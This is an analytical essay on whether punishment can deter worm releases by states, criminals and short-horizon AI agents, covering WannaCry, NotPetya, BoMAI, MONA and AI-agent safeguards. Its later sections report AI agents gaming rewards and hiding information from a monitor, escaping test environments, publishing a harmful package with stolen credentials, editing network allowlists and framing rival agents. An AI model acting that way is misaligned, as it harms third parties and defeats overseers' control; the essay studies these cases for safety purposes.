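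Suspicion fell on North Korea for WannaCry and on Russia for NotPetya within days, but governments took months to blame them publicly. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, the following September. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*, reports that the White House promised "international consequences" and that the Kremlin called the accusation groundless. Russia had already cited infections of its own computers in its defense.

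The European Union imposed sanctions over both worms in July 2020. That October, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Prosecutors put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Russia and North Korea are unlikely to hand over their own people, so the charges mostly restrict where the accused can travel.

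### Who pays when the attacker does not

NotPetya's victims could not collect from Russia, so some tried their insurers. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under all-risk property policies, and Mondelez claimed about $100 million from Zurich. The insurers refused, citing exclusions for hostile or warlike action by a government. Official statements blaming Russia were meant to put pressure on it, but they also helped the insurers' case.

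A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved in some way. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court heard the case. Mondelez and Zurich had settled in 2022 without disclosing the terms. Lloyd's of London has since required insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies. The lawsuits and new exclusions determine how victims and insurers divide the loss, but they don't make the people who released the worm pay any of it.

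### What deterrence needs

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, defines deterrence in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) as making somebody believe that an action will cost them more than they expect to gain. For punishment to do this, the actor must expect to exist when it arrives, care about what happens then, be identifiable, and believe the threat. These conditions fit into one line. Let B be what the actor expects to gain from a release and C the cost of the punishment. Let p be the actor's own estimate of the chance of being caught and punished, and w the weight, from 0 to 1, that the actor gives to the time when that would happen. The threat deters only if

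w · p · C > B

Suppose the punishment would harm an actor ten times as much as the release would benefit them. An actor who cares as much about the future as the present (w = 1) holds back if the chance of punishment is above 10 percent. With w = 0.5, the chance has to exceed 20 percent, and with w below 0.1, even certain punishment doesn't deter the actor.

Nye describes three other ways to discourage an attack. Denial means defending so well that attacking looks futile. Entanglement means that the attack would also hurt the attacker, for instance through trade. Norms discourage attacks because breaking them damages the attacker's reputation. Denial and entanglement do not require anyone to identify the attacker. Nye first says that attribution is not a large factor for norms either, but later says that they need some degree of it. The later statement is more convincing, because an attack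 can't damage the attacker's reputation if nobody knows who was responsible.

A government can act against a suspected attacker without proof that would satisfy a court, using intelligence it would never show a jury. Attackers also cannot know how well they have hidden. But people sometimes blame the wrong attacker. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for a theft of data from the bank JPMorgan Chase until US prosecutors traced it to a criminal gang.

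Nye also mentions a penalty that doesn't require identifying the attacker. If the victim publishes the attacker's code and vendors patch the flaw, the attacker loses an expensive exploit. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya did not face this penalty, because EternalBlue was already public.

Nye wrote the article just before those two worms were released, and they fit his argument fairly well. He warned that entanglement might do little to restrain North Korea, which has few ties to the world economy. Russia has more to lose, but its military released NotPetya, which hit Russian companies, and Nye notes that miscalculation can defeat any kind of deterrence. Norms did not prevent NotPetya either. In 2015 a United Nations expert group had proposed restraint in attacking certain civilian targets, and the leaders of the G20 countries, including Russia, endorsed its report. Nye's later column in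 The Strategist, *Deterrence in cyberspace*, adds the doctrine of "persistent engagement," under which a government continually disrupts its adversaries' operations to make attacks more expensive.

### Does it ever work?

Conficker is the best case for deterrence among criminals. It infected about ten million machines from late 2008, but its makers never used them for a major attack. Halstead and Righetti, citing the journalist Mark Bowden, write that the worm spread further than the Ukrainian criminal group behind it had intended and became "too hot to use" because it drew so much attention.

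Defenders give a different explanation, which in Nye's terms would be denial. Infected machines looked for instructions at 250 web addresses a day, and those with later versions of the worm at 50,000. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked these addresses before the author could use them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government based on interviews with coalition members, reports that nearly all of them thought this had kept the author from controlling the machines.

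Blocking cannot fully explain the absence of a serious attack. The author still updated nearly a million machines to a newer version in early 2009, and that April some of them received spam software and a fake antivirus program. A million machines would have been enough for a serious attack. But the Rendon Group also found the author's intent unclear, so nobody may ever have planned one. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists the coalition's failure to identify the author among its main shortcomings. If fear of arrest did hold the author back, it did so before anyone had publicly named them.

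The threat of being caught did not prevent Conficker's release. At most, it stopped the worm's makers from sending a command later, which was a separate decision because Conficker was built to wait for instructions. NotPetya carried its destructive payload from the start, so its creators had no such decision to make once it was running.

Other criminals seem to weigh the consequences. Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal group that has released a worm designed to damage as many systems as possible. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, said it avoided certain industries for this reason. Profit also explains some of the restraint, since negotiating with a few rich victims is easier than collecting from hundreds of thousands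 of poor ones. North Korea made little from WannaCry, but its targeted attacks took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

The main evidence that the threat of being caught could deter states is that Russia has released no comparable worm since NotPetya. The damage to Russian firms and the foreign reaction may have discouraged Russia from releasing another. Halstead and Righetti also suggest that Russia may lack a suitable exploit, or may prefer to save its exploits for spying.

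Nine years without another such worm are weak evidence of deterrence. Halstead and Righetti count one destructive worm by a top-level state in 26 years, or about 4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next nine years is about 70 percent even if nothing had changed. The war in Ukraine makes the absence somewhat stronger evidence, because a state at war has more reason to use such a weapon. Russian hackers wiped Ukrainian computers in 2022, but with programs that did not spread around the world. They may have feared uncontrolled spread, or they may have lacked another exploit like EternalBlue. Unit 74455 was not deterred from all destructive attacks, since the same indictment covers its attack on the Winter Olympics in February 2018, less than eight months after NotPetya.

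Deterrence is least reliable against individuals, because there are so many of them. In their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked, for each class of attacker, how likely it was that at least one member would be willing, within a year, to release a data-damaging worm if able to.

| Class of attacker | Authors | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |
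| Individual professionals | 85 percent | 85 percent | 99 percent |
| Teams of ten | 4 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| State teams of 100 | 4 percent | 57 percent | 18 percent |
| State teams of 1,000 | 3 percent | 35 percent | 5 percent |

Only four experts answered this part, and they disagreed with the authors about every class of organized group. The high figures for individuals are easier to defend. If 10,000 people could release such a worm, and the threat of prison had a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each of them, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one would go ahead.

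### An agent that ends with its task

Now suppose the actor is a short-horizon AI agent, whose run ends when its task does. It fails the first condition because it will no longer exist when it would be punished, and the second because none of its goals concern that time. In the formula, w is zero, so the left side cannot exceed B, whatever the values of p and C. The other two conditions may well hold. Its operator might identify it from its records within minutes, and the agent might correctly predict this, but that would give it no reason to act differently.

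Catching the agent and shutting it down after the release does not recall the worm's copies, and the agent loses little or nothing if its run was about to end anyway. Developers can retrain the model so that later runs behave better, but the prospect of retraining deters the agent only if it cares about what happens to later versions of itself.

A penalty could still work if it arrived during the task. An agent trying to finish its job would have a reason not to attack another machine if a monitor would cancel the job at the first attempt. The monitor would have to act within minutes or hours, before the release, whereas governments took months to publicly attribute WannaCry and NotPetya.

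Denial works best here among Nye's other mechanisms, because an exploit fails on a patched machine whatever the attacker cares about. Entanglement would matter only if the worm interfered with the agent's own work before the task ended. A norm enforced through reputation would not deter an agent with no future dealings, although training might give the model an aversion to breaking into computers that does not depend on the risk of being caught.

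### The people behind the agent

The threat of being caught could influence the people and firms that build an AI agent, deploy it or give it tasks. They will still exist next year, have money and reputations to lose, and can take precautions such as limiting the agent's permissions.

The law under which Morris was convicted would not easily apply to someone who asks an agent to translate a program and whose agent then breaks into other machines. It required intentional access, and the Second Circuit quoted a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The person in this example has been careless at most. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but it still requires a knowing or intentional act at the start.

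People can be held liable for carelessness in civil court. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the damage. Halstead and Righetti note that California and New York have also passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks.

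A revised European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by a defect do not have to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers the destruction of personal data but compensates only individuals, so a company in Maersk's position could not claim under it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

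Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns. A firm with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether its agent causes $50 million in damage or NotPetya's estimated $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the difference, and an insurer that expected to pay would have a reason to demand precautions. Nye similarly argues for regulations that would help insurers price the security practices of private firms. The NotPetya lawsuits suggest that compulsory policies would need to state clearly which attacks they cover.

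The threat of being caught can deter a release only if investigators can connect the agent to somebody. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. A related paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), adds that people could use an identifier to find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, but ordinary coding agents are not automatically in that class.

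Identifiers and logs work best when a company runs the model on its own servers and keeps the records there. Anthropic could reconstruct what its warring agents had done because it controlled the experiment. Records on a machine the agent controls are less reliable. The worm on FakeCorp could alter its own logs, and some of Anthropic's agents planted code that looked like another agent's work.

With an open-weight model, there may be no company able to keep records, because anyone can run the model on their own hardware and remove whatever adds the identifier. Chan and colleagues consider asking providers of computing power and online services to help. A website could refuse agents without an identifier, but that would not keep out a worm that enters through a security flaw. If the worm then runs its model on captured computers, the records lead first to the victims. Investigators would still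 have to find the machine where the worm started, as Kumar and colleagues did for Witty, and then the person who used that machine.

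## What a short horizon prevents and what it does not

Punishment can't deter a short-horizon agent, because the agent gives no weight to anything after its task. Some researchers see the same indifference as a safety feature, because it removes the reasons an agent with long-term goals has to gather money and computing power, to behave well until people stop watching, and to resist shutdown.

### The case for short horizons

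Evan Hubinger worried that an AI system might cooperate during training so that it could pursue other goals later. A myopic (short-horizon) agent has no reason to do this, because it gains nothing from waiting. But Hubinger thought myopia was insufficient on its own, and wanted to combine it with a task that is safe to do well and with training that includes a search for bad behavior.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the idea into a design called BoMAI. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any steps left over earn nothing. At step j of an episode whose steps run from 0 to m − 1, the agent chooses actions to maximize the expected value of

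r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)

where each r is the reward for one step. The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward in the sum. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it. An ordinary reward maximizer, they argue, would eventually try to seize control of its own reward and of anyone who might interfere.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. It also proves that BoMAI probably ends up with no ambitions outside the sealed room where it runs. This second proof needs an extra assumption, because the agent has to learn how the world works and could get it wrong. For example, it might suspect that someone tampering with the computer's memory after the episode could still raise its reward. Running the algorithm would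 take an impossible amount of computation, and the follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), acknowledges that it is not practical.

The sealed room matters as much as the short horizon, because a coding agent with an Internet connection can affect other computers and benefit from doing so before its episode ends. For example, if it needs more processors for a calculation, it can capture them in the tenth minute and use them in the twentieth.

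### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues developed a training method, MONA, that works on existing language models. It combines a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its results, since otherwise the agent could learn any trick that produces good-looking results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones.

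"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well in training and badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on the thorough tests.

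In the other experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

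In the third experiment, a simple simulation, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with a longer horizon blocked the camera and collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The overseer's independence was essential. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decision that followed from each summary, the model went back to encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries.

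The experiments are small, with only two steps per episode in the language-model cases, but they show fairly clearly that MONA can prevent cheating that needs several coordinated steps. It doesn't prevent cheating in one step, so a model in the programming task could still write code that contains the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it can reduce performance and people can still catch most cheating in other ways.

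The MONA paper gives the example of an agent trained to make money that discovers it can email ransomware to people, but a scanner catches the outgoing code. With ordinary training against that scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code earns no extra approval. MONA removes the incentive to hide the attack in this example, but the scanner is still needed to block the ransomware.

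### The argument from worms

A worm could cause this kind of one-step harm on a much larger scale. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All of a worm's harm can follow from one act, its release.
2. That act can fit inside one episode.
3. Nothing after the release depends on the agent's motivation.
4. Therefore, a short horizon does not rule out the harm.

Slammer supports the first premise because nobody steered it after its release, but some other worms don't. Conficker waited for instructions, and its makers never ordered a major attack. Witty's author may have broken into about a hundred machines before releasing it. Still, the argument requires only that some worms work as Slammer did.

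The second premise is clearly true of releasing a worm, because starting a program takes seconds. It is much less clear that an agent could also write a damaging worm within one episode.

The third premise holds for any fixed worm. It also held for the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues ran on FakeCorp, even though its copies kept making choices. The researchers divided those choices among many separate calls to the model, each with its own prompt, and ordinary software stored the results and made the next call. The attack lasted a week, but the model didn't need a goal that lasted that long.

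The conclusion doesn't imply that a release is likely. A far-sighted agent could also release a worm, and would have more reasons to do so. It might want copies that would survive its own shutdown, or save an exploit for when it would do the most damage. A short horizon removes those reasons, but a worm could still get out in at least four other ways.

### Four routes to a release

A short horizon gives an agent no reason to refuse when a user asks it to release a worm, because the release is then its immediate task and the long-term aim is the user's. The FakeCorp worm, for example, spread because the researchers built it to spread. MONA would not help if the attacker were also the overseer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can make the model refuse, but the FakeCorp worm used an open-weight model.

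**The agent makes a mistake.** Morris misjudged how fast his worm would copy itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes another kind of mistake, in which an agent is wrong about whether the machines it attacks are real. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of text. It was told in its prompt that it had no Internet access, but a set-up error had given it access. It published a harmful package on the real PyPI registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

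Early in the run, Claude reasoned that publishing the package on the real Internet would be "NOT okay." It then decided that the environment was a simulation, partly because the machines' calendars said 2026. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The package was not a worm, because it did not copy itself. But if it had carried copying code like Shai-Hulud's, any of the 15 systems that held a publishing token could have passed it on.

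Self-copying code helps an agent with its present task. Anthropic reports that three rival programming agents used such code in runs of at most four hours. In the same post, Anthropic warns that agents may follow instructions literally and "myopically," at the expense of broader objectives. A short horizon could make this worse, because an agent would value the code's help during a dispute with its rivals and give no weight to any trouble the code causes afterward.

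**The agent is indifferent to what happens afterward.** Let b be what a plan earns during the episode, H the harm it does later, and w the weight the agent gives to the future. The agent ranks plans by

b − w · H

and when w is zero, H drops out. Suppose an agent can finish a job in 50 minutes and leave self-copying code running, or take 52 minutes and remove the code first. If it earns more for finishing sooner, it leaves the code, whether H is one lost file or all the damage NotPetya did. It also wouldn't spend two extra minutes making the code more destructive. Indifference removes the motive for harm and the motive for care alike.

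Cohen and colleagues recognized a version of this problem, in which BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and afterward would have no incentive to disable the threat. They did not think this extremely dangerous, because BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could do nothing. That reasoning doesn't apply to a worm already on the Internet, which can act without an operator's help.

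People who release worms sometimes change their minds, as the developer of EternalRocks did when shutting it down within weeks. A short-horizon agent could not do that after its episode ended, and during the episode it would have no reason to build in an off switch. MONA could make the agent somewhat more careful, because the overseer's approval can take later harm into account. But the approval would account only for harm the overseer foresaw, and Morris did not foresee what his own worm would do.

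### Could one episode contain the work?

The second premise is the easiest to attack. NSA analysts reportedly took nearly a year to produce EternalBlue, and the rest of WannaCry took further months of skilled work. If a damaging worm takes that long to write, an agent could hardly write one during a short job. A short-horizon agent also wouldn't prepare one over many episodes on its own initiative, because the preparation would bring it no benefit in the earlier episodes.

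But an agent can do much more in an hour than a person can. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore measures tasks by how long people take to do them. Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to complete software tasks that a model solves half the time. METR's estimate was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra (2026) gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The range is wide because METR had few very long tasks.

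METR has since added longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers models that can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal reports that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would fairly soon be able to finish a single task the size of the 2017 projects. The table uses Halstead and Righetti's labor estimates.

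| Work | Person-months | Doublings from one week | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry without its exploit, lowest estimate | 3 | 3.7 | 13 |
| WannaCry without its exploit, middle estimate | 12 | 5.7 | 21 |
| EternalBlue, middle estimate | 36 | 7.3 | 26 |

These dates are very rough. The labor estimates are guesses, the trend may change, and the dates assume a model that succeeds only half the time. Fithian also finds that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

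Models are also weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This weakness gives less protection against worms than it might, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, and models have improved fastest at tasks that a computer can check. A prediction of how far a worm will spread is harder to check. AI could therefore become good at writing worms before it becomes good at predicting what they will do.

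Direct evidence about exploits suggests the table may be too cautious. Halstead and Righetti write that the leading models of 2025 were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them, and that this changed dramatically with Claude Mythos in 2026. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects together, the Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the Opus 4.8 agents found 41. In July, OpenAI's models used a zero-day to break out of a test environment before reaching Hugging Face's systems, though this was still well short of an elite exploit.

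If the exploit already exists, much of the work of making a worm is already done. WannaCry was spreading within four weeks of EternalBlue's publication. An agent that found a finished worm, such as the Shai-Hulud code that appeared on GitHub, would only have to start it.

The objection is partly right. Published exploits work on fewer machines every month as owners install patches, and nobody has reported an agent that wrote a new elite exploit, built a worm around it and released it in one episode. Longer projects are possible if a person or a program keeps assigning the next part, but then the persistence comes from outside the agent. An agent doing an ordinary job therefore looks unlikely, for now, to release a worm like WannaCry by accident. The objection is much weaker when a user asks for a worm, or when the worm is a slower one that uses stolen passwords and known weaknesses.

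### Safeguards that do not depend on the horizon

Developers can run an agent in isolation, so that its code cannot reach outside machines. This would have kept Claude's package off PyPI, but only if somebody had checked the isolation. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, thought the environment was isolated. Anthropic now says that testing every route to the Internet beforehand and watching the logs live could have prevented such incidents or made them less likely. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. OpenAI's case shows that even a real barrier can have an unknown flaw, so isolation should not be the only safeguard.

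Limits on network access can contain an agent that needs some connection. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a research model that could not reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 others on the Internet. It broke into one company's application, then realized that the company was real and stopped. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the first scan. The list has to be enforced from outside the agent's machine, because the FakeCorp worm edited the list it could reach.

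A rule could also require a person to approve any code before it leaves the machine. Claude had to register an email account to publish its package, and while doing so it searched for a free phone number and tried to get money to pay for one. A reviewer who saw that history would have had good reason to refuse the upload. The same rule on npm would have stopped machines infected with Shai-Hulud from publishing new versions under their owners' names, if the owners had read what they approved.

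Developers can also penalize side effects. Replying to Hubinger, the researcher Alex Turner suggested that a system should pursue its goal while penalizing itself for becoming more able to achieve it. In Anthropic's programming conflict, such a penalty would have lowered an agent's score for locking out its rivals. David Krueger objected that the size of the penalty might be hard to set. The two agreed that developers need only a lower bound on how much more impact a catastrophe has than a reasonable plan, and a rough idea of how high reasonable plans can score. Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, catastrophes have an impact of at least 1,000, and no plan scores more than 10 before the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 per unit of impact then takes at most 0.1 from a reasonable plan's score but at least 100 from a catastrophic plan's, which is more than any plan can score.

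For a worm, the penalty would have to include predicted effects after the episode. In the earlier example of a worm that doubles every 21 minutes, a worm released one hour before the episode ended would have infected seven machines by the end of the episode and 62,000 five hours later. A penalty based on seven infections would do little to discourage the release.

Restricting access to models that can write exploits mainly guards against users who ask for a worm. It might have an effect like keeping EternalBlue secret, which would have forced WannaCry's creators to find another way to make their February version spread. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the July incidents, but the company had switched them off to test the models' full abilities. Restrictions would not have stopped the FakeCorp worm, because anyone could already download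 its model.
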